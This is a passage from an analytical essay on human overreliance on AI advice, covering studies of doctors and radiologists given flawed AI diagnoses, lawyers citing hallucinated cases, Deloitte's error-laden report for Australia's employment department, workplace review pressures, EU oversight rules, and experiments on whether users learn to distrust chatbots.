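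Doctors given sound AI recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. The first group ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second.

These averages cover all six cases, including the three without errors. If both groups did equally well on those three, the second group put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the flawed cases. The errors misled many doctors, but on this estimate most diagnoses in those cases were still right.

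Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so we can't tell whether it helped, only that it didn't fully protect them. The trial also had no group without AI for comparison. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review by Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), describes another simulated study, in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were without help. The review also cites evidence that junior trainees and non-specialists accept wrong output more often, which fits the pattern among the radiologists.

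A Spanish trial shows how much a comparison without AI advice can change a study's conclusions. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors carry out 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and suggested likely diagnoses, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only 140 of them. In the other 120, the software only recorded the suggestions, so the researchers could count how often doctors made the same mistake as the AI without having seen its answer.

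| AI's main suggestion | Doctor agreed after seeing it | Doctor agreed without seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 82% (73 of 89) | 64% (47 of 73) |
| Wrong | 57% (29 of 51) | 40% (19 of 47) |

(The paper gives the counts for wrong suggestions directly. The denominators for right ones assume that all the remaining suggestions were right.)

Doctors who saw the AI's wrong suggestions agreed with 57% of them. But the last column shows that doctors often made the same errors without the AI, presumably because the same misleading symptoms led both to the same mistake. Seeing a wrong suggestion raised agreement with it by about 17 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09).

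Seeing a right suggestion raised agreement by about 18 points. Wrong suggestions influenced doctors about as much as right ones, so there is little sign here that expertise helped them tell which to believe. The doctors still benefited, because the AI was right about 62% of the time. They included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with its help, compared with 62.3% without it.

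The trial probably overstates how much the assistant helps. The doctors without it couldn't look anything up, and the company that makes it is among the researchers' listed affiliations. The benefit also came from the harder cases, and on the easiest quarter of cases, doctors with AI did about 8 points worse than those without it. But the researchers judged difficulty by how well the unaided doctors had done in the same trial, so some cases may count as easy only because those doctors were lucky on them, which would exaggerate the harm.

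Radiologists rejected far more wrong answers in a larger experiment, reported by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. The researchers gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, each with at least one scan. Some radiologists worked alone. Others saw GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

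Radiologists who saw a single diagnosis or step-by-step reasoning adopted only 25 to 31% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses, while the puzzle-solvers in Shaw and Nave's first study adopted about 80% of wrong answers. Radiologists who saw a ranked list adopted a wrong first-placed diagnosis much more often, 63% of the time when its explanation was correct and 80% when the explanation was also wrong. Doctors use such lists in their own work, and the familiar format may have made the model's answer look more carefully considered. But GPT-4 made between four and seven errors depending on the format, so the groups weren't all judging the same mistakes.

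Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those working alone. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's errors. That is doubtful, because radiologists adopted about as many wrong diagnoses with the reasoning as with a bare answer. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, getting 80% of the cases right instead of 75%. When the researchers looked only at cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect, although a statistical model that adjusted for GPT-4's errors still showed a benefit. GPT-4's better answers probably explain at least part of the radiologists' improvement.

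### Doctors in ordinary practice

Doctors can also do worse by making too little use of a good system. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the trial had 50 doctors, about half still in specialist training. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sánchez reports that the model alone scored 92%.

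The doctors with GPT-4 would therefore have done much better by handing in its answers. Some may have rejected a right answer, while others may have asked poor questions and never received one. Medical Economics cites evidence that people often override algorithms even after learning the algorithm is more accurate, and that highly trained experts, including doctors, do this most. So expertise may make doctors more willing to reject advice without making them much better at judging which advice to reject.

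The closest thing to a field measurement of *a*, the share of errors that people act on, comes from older software that reads electrocardiograms, the traces of a heart's electrical activity. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which doctors accepted the software's reading in a quarter of the cases where it had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. In 10% of cases, patients received drugs they didn't need. If the doctors corrected the rest, they caught about three quarters of the software's false diagnoses. But they could check each reading against the trace, which is easier than checking most of a chatbot's claims.

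In breast screening, the benefits of AI can outweigh the errors that doctors let through. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial in which about 106,000 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or by the standard method, usually two radiologists. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method. Wrong suggestions from the AI may still have misled some of these readers, as they misled Dratsch's radiologists.

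Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs of deference in ordinary hospital work. Their trial involved 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two Chinese hospitals. Two thirds of the patients first talked to a chatbot, which wrote the specialist a report containing a medical history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report. Consultations with patients who had used the chatbot by themselves were 28.7% shorter than consultations with patients who had not used it.

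The researchers then tested whether a computer could tell which notes came from doctors who had received a report, and it did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans, and call this "compelling evidence" that doctors weren't directly adopting the chatbot's output.

The test could probably detect wholesale copying of text, but it could miss a doctor who reads "probably asthma" and writes "asthma" in an otherwise ordinary note. When doctors recorded a diagnosis, it agreed with the chatbot's more than 90% of the time. That could mean that doctors followed the chatbot, or that both were usually right. Of the 72 doctors who found the chatbot useful for their decisions, 63 named its diagnostic suggestions as one of its most valuable features, so they evidently paid attention to them. The trial is reassuring about copying, but the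 researchers planted no errors, so it doesn't show how the specialists would have responded to a wrong report.

Expertise may also weaken as professionals use AI, as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that can become cancerous. When doctors worked without AI, they found such growths in 28.4% of patients before AI became routine and in 22.4% afterward. The study compared two periods, so other changes between them may have contributed to the drop.

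### Lawyers and invented cases

Lawyers have repeatedly cited invented cases in court filings, even though looking up a case's name and number takes little expertise and a lawyer who signs an American court filing is responsible for what it contains.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's lawsuit against an airline. His lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up, and the airline's lawyers couldn't find them. In June 2023 the court imposed a $5,000 penalty. According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, the court found that the two lawyers acted in bad faith, through "conscious avoidance" and misleading statements. They may have overtrusted ChatGPT at first, but conscious avoidance means choosing not to confirm something you already suspect, so overtrust isn't the whole explanation.

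Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions in which courts have dealt with AI-generated falsehoods, usually fake citations. The database listed 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot*, 2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

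The number of new cases now seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. He mostly credits better AI models and tools, which would mean that AI is making errors less often, not that lawyers have become more careful.

Some of the apparent decline probably comes from a delay in finding cases. Vaquill counted 2,184 entries in mid-October, and Charlotin had since added 150. Only 117 of his entries were from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions must date from earlier quarters, and those totals may grow further.

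AI errors in legal filings are also becoming harder to find. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, cites a federal appeals court's observation that the errors are now often false quotations or false statements of law. A clerk can find out in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but somebody has to read a real case to find out that it doesn't support a claim. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (2026) describes polished filings in which every citation is real but no lawyer seems to have thought through the argument.

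Professionals who buy a specialised tool still need to check its answers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research that found errors in 17 to 33% of answers from legal research systems that retrieve real documents. In one case described by Vaquill, the lawyer had used CoCounsel, a product made for lawyers.

### How courts respond

Courts mostly punish lawyers after the event. Vaquill downloaded the database in October and found 587 American entries involving lawyers. Of these, 116 recorded a professional sanction and 158 recorded a payment. The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was just over $110,000. In June 2026, a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court said it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they tried to correct the filing.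 Amir (2026) reports in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* that one judge removed the lawyers on both sides.

Some courts also try to prevent the errors. UNC Law Library describes a new rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. The rule makes the duty to check more explicit, but lawyers already had that duty when they cited the fake cases.

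Judges have started to expect opposing lawyers to check citations too. In a California appeal described by ABA Journal, the court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations and quotations. It found the appeal frivolous but refused to make him pay the other side's legal fees, because their lawyers hadn't reported the fabrications. Those lawyers apparently learned of the fabrications only when the court raised the matter.

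### The missing denominator

Charlotin's database covers only documented cases, so it doesn't measure how often lawyers defer to AI. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026), from Clio, which sells software to law firms, counts about 955 documented cases among roughly 40 million American court cases since January 2023, or about one in 42,000. Charlotin thinks there aren't many cases, all things considered.

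But most of those 40 million cases probably contained no AI-generated citation that anyone could have checked. As with the AI Incident Database, we can't calculate *a* from Charlotin's database, because it leaves out the errors that lawyers caught before filing. If AI gave American lawyers an invented case 2,000 times, the 587 entries would mean that they filed at least 29% of them. If it did so 200,000 times, they could have filed as few as 0.3%.

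The database can't show how well legal training protects people either, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and people representing themselves prepare with AI. People representing themselves account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries, or 59%. In a separate UK collection, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), they account for 64 of 100 entries and lawyers for 18. Lee warns that the UK figures don't establish comparative rates of error. His collection also includes suspected cases, and some false citations may have nothing to do with AI. In Canada, courts found or presumed that AI was responsible in 102 of 138 decisions involving fictitious cases, according to National Magazine (2026).

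By design, the database also lists only errors that somebody noticed. Charlotin says in *AI Hallucination Cases* that it doesn't track all fake citations. The lawyers missed these errors, but an opponent or judge usually caught them before the invented law could decide the case. The errors still wasted time and money, and they may have damaged the clients' cases. The worst outcome would be a judgment based on law that doesn't exist, and if nobody noticed the error, that judgment would be missing from the database.

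Catching an error doesn't always prevent it from happening again. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York appeal in which opposing counsel found six non-existent cases in the opening brief. The reply brief acknowledged "a serious error" but cited more non-existent cases, and the filings eventually contained 23 fake citations.

Lawyers have opponents with a strong reason to look for their mistakes, but doctors generally don't. Two radiologists may read the same mammogram, but a family doctor's diagnosis often gets no routine review, so if she accepts a wrong answer from an AI, the mistake may be discovered only when the patient fails to recover.

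## Reliance imposed by cost pressure and institutional convenience

The doctors and lawyers in the previous section could mostly decide how carefully to check an answer. Many people who work with AI can't, because their employer decides how much time they get and how hard it is to disagree with the software. An organisation can therefore depend on a flawed system even if nobody in it overestimates the system.

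Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that people also rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload, but they still describe overreliance as emerging from misplaced trust or expectations. An insurance clerk who follows a score she distrusts doesn't fit that description.

### A reviewer with 2.4 minutes per decision

Suppose a benefits office uses AI to draft 200 decisions a day, and one employee reviews them in an eight-hour shift. If she takes no breaks, she has 2.4 minutes for each draft. She knows that the AI gets 5% of its drafts wrong, or about ten a day. Checking a draft properly against the applicant's documents takes 12 minutes, so she can check only 40 in a shift, and those will contain two of the ten errors on average. If she skims all 200 instead, she will catch only the errors she can spot in 2.4 minutes.

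Her manager may know the error rate too. Suppose an employee needs 15 minutes to write a decision without AI:

| How the office works | Minutes per decision | Staff needed for 200 decisions a day |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 15 | 6.25 |
| AI drafts with a full check | 12 | 5 |
| AI drafts with a quick look | 2.4 | 1 |

The AI saves 1.25 posts if staff check everything and 5.25 if one person skims. About three quarters of the larger saving comes from dropping full checks. Once the office has cut its staff to one reviewer, it would have to hire four more people to restore them.

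These numbers are invented, but real agencies face this kind of pressure. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) describe American agencies with high caseloads and too few resources turning to technology to close the gap. The patent office, for example, handles more than a million applications a year and is testing AI to shorten its searches.

Automation can save a lot of time. According to FedTech's *The AI Use That’s Producing Results for Federal Agencies* (2026), an automated system helped the US Department of Veterans Affairs cut its average time for processing a claim from 141 days to 81. Getting a payment two months sooner matters to a veteran, and may be worth some extra errors. But processing time doesn't measure how many claims the department got wrong, so a manager who watches only that figure won't notice if reviewers stop checking the system's work.

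### Why agreeing is easier than overriding

Some agencies require employees to write a justification and get a supervisor's approval before overriding an algorithm, but not before agreeing with it. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) cites the child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, as an example. If each justification takes the benefits reviewer ten minutes, overriding all ten wrong drafts would take 100 minutes and leave her 1.9 minutes to read each draft. Every error she reports leaves her less time to find the next one, so she has good reason to report only the obvious ones.

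Requiring people to give reasons for overriding an algorithm isn't necessarily a mistake. Green reviews evidence that people often override algorithms in the wrong cases, and the requirement may prevent some of those overrides. He lists it among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate.

Fear of blame can also discourage reviewers from overriding the software. A reviewer who approves a wrong draft can blame the software, but she alone is responsible if she overrides a correct one. If everyone blames the reviewer or the vendor when an error becomes public, the manager who set the quota has little reason to change it.

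The people who suffer the errors usually had no part in choosing the system. Unlike a shop's customers, people claiming unemployment benefits can't go elsewhere. PA Times reports that Michigan's unemployment system, MiDAS, wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud between 2013 and 2015, and that a state audit found an error rate of 93%. In The Star's *Trump's AI push raises red flags for poorest Americans* (2025), Kevin De Liban, who works on the use of AI in public benefits, says such systems arrive first in communities with "the fewest resources to fight back".

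Financial pressure can also favour more checking. Michigan has begun using an AI tool to help employees read food-benefit cases line by line before it pays the benefits, according to Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). A new federal law makes each state pay a share of these benefits that depends on its payment error rate, so mistakes now cost the state money. But this incentive protects applicants only against errors that count towards the rate, and if a wrongful refusal doesn't count, the state saves nothing by catching it.

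### What pressure did in an experiment

If haste makes people defer to AI, a deadline should increase deference in the laboratory too. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 people to spot fake hotel reviews, the task Schemmer and colleagues had used. Each person judged 24 reviews, and the AI's advice was right on half of them. On eight reviews, a right answer earned a $0.50 bonus. On another eight, a wrong answer also cost $0.80. On the remaining eight, people earned the bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. About a third of the participants saw only the AI's verdict, a third also saw highlights on words that had influenced it, and a third saw an explanation written by ChatGPT.

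The time limit lowered accuracy slightly. One participant wrote that in the timed cases "I ended up relying on the AI's decision", and Haduong and Smith think that stress made people rely on the AI more. Their figures don't quite fit that account. Among people who saw ChatGPT's explanations, the time limit made them more likely to give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, but less likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was right. Greater deference would have increased both kinds of switch, so hurrying seems instead to have made them worse at telling good advice from bad.

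Participants also hurried more than they needed to, taking about 30 seconds per review with no time limit and about 20 seconds with a 30-second limit. A deadline may therefore do harm even when it leaves enough time for the work. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, too, a time limit lowered accuracy but hardly changed the share of wrong answers that people adopted.

The threat of losing money made people more careful but not much more accurate. They spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice. Yet both those who saw no explanation and those who saw ChatGPT's explanation became somewhat more likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one. Only the group shown highlighted words improved, accepting more right advice and no more wrong advice.

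The results for trust didn't fit the overtrust account either. People who reported more trust in the AI were less likely to switch to its answer, whether it was right or wrong. They rated their trust after the task, so some may have trusted the AI because it had agreed with them from the start.

All this is weak evidence about the benefits reviewer. People can barely tell fake hotel reviews from real ones, so extra care could do little to improve their accuracy. A reviewer with the applicant's file in front of her could gain much more from another ten minutes.

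### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for jobseekers. Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025) puts the price at A$439,000. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025, and the academic Christopher Rudge then identified errors in it that he called hallucinations.

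According to emails that DEWR later released, the report cited one non-existent book six times, with page numbers. It also attributed a quotation to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs, and misspelled the judge's name.

DEWR had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to help analyse computer code. In a September 2025 letter, DEWR noted that Deloitte had also used AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a legal case, and that Deloitte had confirmed these tools probably contributed to the errors. Deloitte hadn't told DEWR about these other uses, although its own policy required it to.

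Whoever used the tool may have believed it would fill in the citations correctly, which would be overtrust. The released correspondence contains no evidence either way.

There are some signs of haste. Three days before the report was due, a DEWR official sent Deloitte a list of "formatting issues" that included broken links in eleven footnotes. The timetable gave Deloitte one day to deal with such issues. Most of the links just had a stray space in them, and a dead link doesn't prove that a source is invented. Still, the broken links were a chance to check the references, and both sides treated them as a formatting problem.

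A shortage of money is a poor explanation for the mistakes in Deloitte's report. Checking all of its roughly 140 footnotes at five minutes each would have taken under 12 hours, a small cost in a contract of this size. Deloitte also had procedures for catching such mistakes, but in a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed on this occasion".

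Most likely, nobody thought the references mattered enough to check. Deloitte's first list of corrections supports this reading. The firm replaced all six citations of the non-existent book with the same chapter from a real one, and insisted that the substance of the report was unaffected. If one chapter could replace citations to six different passages, the citations probably weren't supporting the argument.

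Before anyone noticed the errors, Deloitte had little incentive to check its footnotes, because clients seldom read them closely. Afterwards, DEWR demanded back the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the price. Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a full review, and the firm supplied a corrected version in September, but the checking was still incomplete. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records another round of corrections in February 2026.

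The jobseekers had the most to lose if the advice was wrong. But in the statement of assurance accompanying its report, *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), Deloitte accepts "no duty of care" to anyone except the government.

### A tool for cancelling contracts at Veterans Affairs

A case from the US Department of Veterans Affairs shows haste and incentive more clearly. In 2025, officials preparing to cancel some of the department's contracts turned to a software engineer with no experience of health care or government. He came from the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body set up by the Trump administration. He quickly built an AI tool to find services the department could do without, and labelled those contracts "MUNCHABLE". According to a ProPublica investigation excerpted in The Jackpot's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*,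 the tool ran on outdated, inexpensive models and made glaring mistakes, including about the size of contracts.

The officials wanted contracts to cancel, and the tool gave them a list. People in that position have little reason to look for errors whose correction would shorten the list, whatever they think of the software. Overtrust may have played a part earlier, if somebody assumed that AI could make up for an engineer's lack of medical knowledge. But people who cared more about speed than accuracy would also be likely to build a cheap tool in a hurry. The harm from the mistakes depends on how many contracts the department cancelled without properly reviewing the tool's output.

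### Human oversight as the standard remedy

Lawmakers usually respond to such problems by requiring a person to oversee the system. The European Union's AI Act does this for "high-risk" systems. Its *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, override its output and stop it. They must also be able "to remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, two competent people must each confirm the match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border control.

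These rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas that include, according to the National Law Review, employment, education, credit and law enforcement. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as medical devices. Systems already in use before those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

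Knowing about automation bias would do little to help the reviewer who has 2.4 minutes per decision. Even in Skitka's cockpit simulation, where checking took only a glance, telling people to verify every instruction had no detectable benefit. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on the companies that provide AI systems and so neglects design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can add a warning to the screen, but the employer sets the reviewer's quota. Article 14 lets providers specify measures for the employer to carry out, but sets no minimum time for a review.

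### How oversight can make a bad system acceptable

Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight that policies on government algorithms require, and that these policies therefore make flawed systems look safe enough to adopt. He examined 41 such policies, including laws, official guidance and documents about particular tools. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

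Suppose an agency makes 200 decisions a day and would normally reject any system that gets more than 5% of them wrong. Because a person will review the output, the agency accepts a system that gets 10% wrong, or 20 a day. If the reviewer catches six of those errors, 14 remain, while a system that met the original standard would have made at most ten without any review. The reviewer helps, but the public is still worse off because the agency lowered its standard in expectation of review.

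Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a computer-generated risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that if the score can't change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and that if it can, the judge's discretion doesn't answer the court's worries about the score's accuracy and fairness.

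The overseer may also end up taking the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the overseer protects the technology, by absorbing the blame. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water's level, and managers had put up with a recurring blockage in the pipes rather than shut down the reactor to fix it. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that they had far less control over the plant than the blame implied.

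Green describes a recent parallel in Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The vendors blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "a horrible investigation", though he also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Overtrust may explain why the detective relied on the match, but it does not explain why a chief who knew that error rate would keep the system.

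### The case for keeping a person in charge

The Detroit system also shows why oversight can be worth having. A tool that is right once in 25 attempts could still help solve crimes if officers treated each match as a lead and checked it properly. Without a person checking the matches, it would be useless or dangerous.

An overseer can miss most errors and still be useful, as long as she corrects more than she introduces. Suppose the benefits reviewer catches three of the day's ten errors and wrongly reverses one correct draft. The office then makes eight wrong decisions instead of ten. If she wrongly reverses four, it makes eleven, and the applicants would be better off without her. Green thinks the second outcome is more typical, and cites judges who often overrode recommendations to release defendants and kept them in jail. But he also cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, where staff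 overrode many of the algorithm's errors. The doctors who corrected about three quarters of an electrocardiogram program's false diagnoses are another encouraging example.

People can also consider circumstances that the software cannot record, and an applicant can argue with a person. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, want to keep public-benefits AI but surround it with human oversight.

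Green doesn't want to leave decisions to machines either. He proposes that an agency justify in writing why an algorithm suits the task, with evidence that its planned oversight works, and then get public approval before using it. The benefits office would have to show that a reviewer can catch enough errors in 2.4 minutes, perhaps by planting some as a test. If she can't, the office would have to hire more reviewers or stop presenting her as a safeguard.

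This puts the burden on the people who control the budget, but tests and public hearings take time, and the old way of working also causes mistakes and delays. If approval had held up the Veterans Affairs claims system for a year, many veterans would have waited longer for their money that year.

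## Whether users learn to distrust chatbots from their errors

One objection is that overtrust should correct itself without new laws or better software. If chatbots make as many mistakes as critics say, people who use them every day should have noticed by now and become more careful. This objection is strongest for the least reliable chatbots, because frequent errors give users more chances to learn.

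A user can learn the right lesson from a chatbot's error only if she notices it, blames the chatbot for it, remembers it, and applies what she learned to the kind of question the chatbot is likely to get wrong again.

### Errors that nobody notices

Suppose a chatbot gets 10% of its answers wrong and its user catches one error in five. Out of 50 answers, on average five are wrong and she notices one, so the chatbot seems 98% reliable when it is 90% reliable. Each answer has a 2% chance of containing an error she catches, so there is a 36% chance (0.98^50) that she notices no errors in all 50.

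A user who misses four out of five of a chatbot's errors could correct her estimate of its error rate if she knew what share she misses, but to learn that she would have to discover the errors she missed.

A user's estimate of a chatbot's error rate can get worse when the chatbot improves. Suppose 10% of its answers contain an error and she catches one error in five. An update then halves the error rate to 5%, but the remaining errors are subtle enough that she catches only one in ten. She now notices an error about once in 200 answers. If she judges the error rate by the errors she notices, her estimate was five times too low before the update and is ten times too low after it. Noticing errors so rarely also makes it harder for her to keep looking for them, as research on vigilance would predict.

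The errors a user notices are a biased sample of the errors a chatbot makes. A tax accountant will spot a chatbot's mistakes about tax, so she has good evidence about how far to trust it there. But she is more likely to need its medical answers, and she has little evidence about how reliable those are.

Even when people see that something has gone wrong, they may blame a person rather than the AI. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) measured trust in a technician, in an AI system and in the two as a team. When the technician failed, trust in the technician fell on all three questions, but trust in the AI and the team did not detectably change. The experiment didn't test whether the effect on the technician was larger than the effect on the AI, so the result is only a hint that people blame the technician more. If people react the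 same way at work, colleagues will lose trust in an employee who passes on a chatbot's mistake but learn little about the chatbot.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Two older findings seem to conflict. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) gave evidence of *algorithm aversion*, in which people trust a computer's advice less than they should. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, summarise the pattern: people stop using simple algorithmic tools after seeing even minor mistakes, and punish the tool more harshly than they would a human adviser. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) had already reported that people lost trust after visible errors. Logg and colleagues (2019), by contrast, found *algorithm appreciation*, in which people prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's.

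The two findings are compatible if people expect a lot of a machine at first and lower their opinion sharply when they see it fail. They will then trust a system too much when its errors stay hidden and too little when the errors are obvious.

An experiment by Jones and colleagues fits this account fairly well. Participants discussed five questions with an adviser, either OpenAI's GPT-5 or another participant, and learned the right answer after each one. Some advisers argued for the right answer on only half of the first four questions. On the first question, 74% of people who disagreed with such an AI adviser switched to its answer, compared with 50% for a human adviser. By the fifth question, these figures had fallen to 55% for the AI and 45% for the human.

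But the participants didn't know for certain who was advising them. Nearly everyone who talked to the AI guessed correctly, while about half of those who talked to a person thought it was an AI. GPT-5 also wrote messages about four times as long as the human advisers did. Its early advantage may therefore have come from better arguments rather than from participants' beliefs about algorithms.

### Learning with and without the right answers

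Three other experiments by Jones and colleagues directly tested whether people learn from a chatbot's errors. Students discussed four questions with GPT-4.5, which argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On a fifth question, it always argued against the student's answer. Only some students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

The table gives the share of students who switched to the AI's answer on the fifth question:

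| Experiment | Correct answers shown? | AI always right before | AI right half the time | AI always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Third | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Students who saw the correct answers became much warier of an AI that had misled them. Those who didn't see them showed no clear difference in how they treated an AI that had given four wrong answers and one that had made no errors, since the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. People solving puzzles in Shaw and Nave's study also rejected more wrong answers when they received feedback, although they were also paid for accuracy.

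The percentages differ so much between experiments because the fifth question was chosen differently. In the first two experiments, it was a question on which the student had little confidence, and the researchers estimate that students this unsure would have switched about 40% of the time by chance. It is therefore less surprising that 61% followed an AI they had seen fail four times. In the third experiment, the fifth question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence.

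Students who never saw the correct answers resisted some errors. In the second experiment, when they disagreed with the AI on the first four questions, they adopted its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% of the time if it was always wrong. Yet on the fifth question, they followed the AI as readily if it had always been wrong as if it had always been right. Apparently, disagreeing with its answers did not convince them that it was unreliable. They may not have been sure enough of their own answers to count the disagreement against it.

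Participants had some sense of how often the AI adviser was wrong, but they didn't act on it. They rated how often it had been wrong on a scale from 1 to 7, giving the consistently wrong AI an average of 4.0 and the consistently right one 3.0.

Learning to distrust the AI was difficult in this test because there were only four conversations, and the researchers picked questions that people find hard and instructed the AI to be as persuasive as possible. But the AI was wrong every time, which should be much easier to detect than being wrong one time in ten.

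Outside the laboratory, feedback on a chatbot's advice often comes late or never, and can be hard to interpret. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't already know, and that outcomes depend on many factors. A job application, for example, can fail for reasons other than a badly written letter.

### What experienced users report

Programmers are better placed than most users to learn from a chatbot's mistakes, because faulty code often fails as soon as someone runs it. Annual surveys by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, show that they have become more distrustful. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reports that the share who trust the accuracy of AI output fell from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025. The share who distrust it rose from 31% to 46%, according to The Letter Two's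 *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025).

Over the same year, the share who used or planned to use AI tools rose from 76% to 84%. This rise may be consistent with the distrust, because a programmer who expects errors, tests the code and still saves time is relying on the tool sensibly. But the survey doesn't show how many wrong suggestions people accept, so we can't tell whether the distrust prevents any harm.

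The Stack Overflow survey can't show that individuals learned from errors. The 2025 survey drew 49,009 responses, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), but it doesn't follow the same programmers from year to year. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that respondents choose whether to take part and may not be representative. Newer users may also be more sceptical than the enthusiasts who adopted the tools first. The figures date from mid-2025, and coding tools have improved greatly since then.

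A smaller survey, Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), suggests the opposite. In it, 38% of people who used AI every day named lack of trust in its results as a barrier to learning with it, compared with 47% of weekly users. If encountering errors made people distrustful, daily users should be more distrustful than weekly users. However, people who distrust AI probably choose to use it less, so the comparison doesn't settle the question.

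Interviews can show how people react to particular errors. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study with 192 participants, concludes that users adjust their trust to the context. But people can describe only the hallucinations they noticed, so their accounts probably make learning look more common than it is.

### Students who responded to errors by using more AI

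Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026), in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, followed 43 software engineering students through a semester-long team project to build a web application. The students could use AI freely. The researchers surveyed them three times and held group discussions with eight teams at the end.

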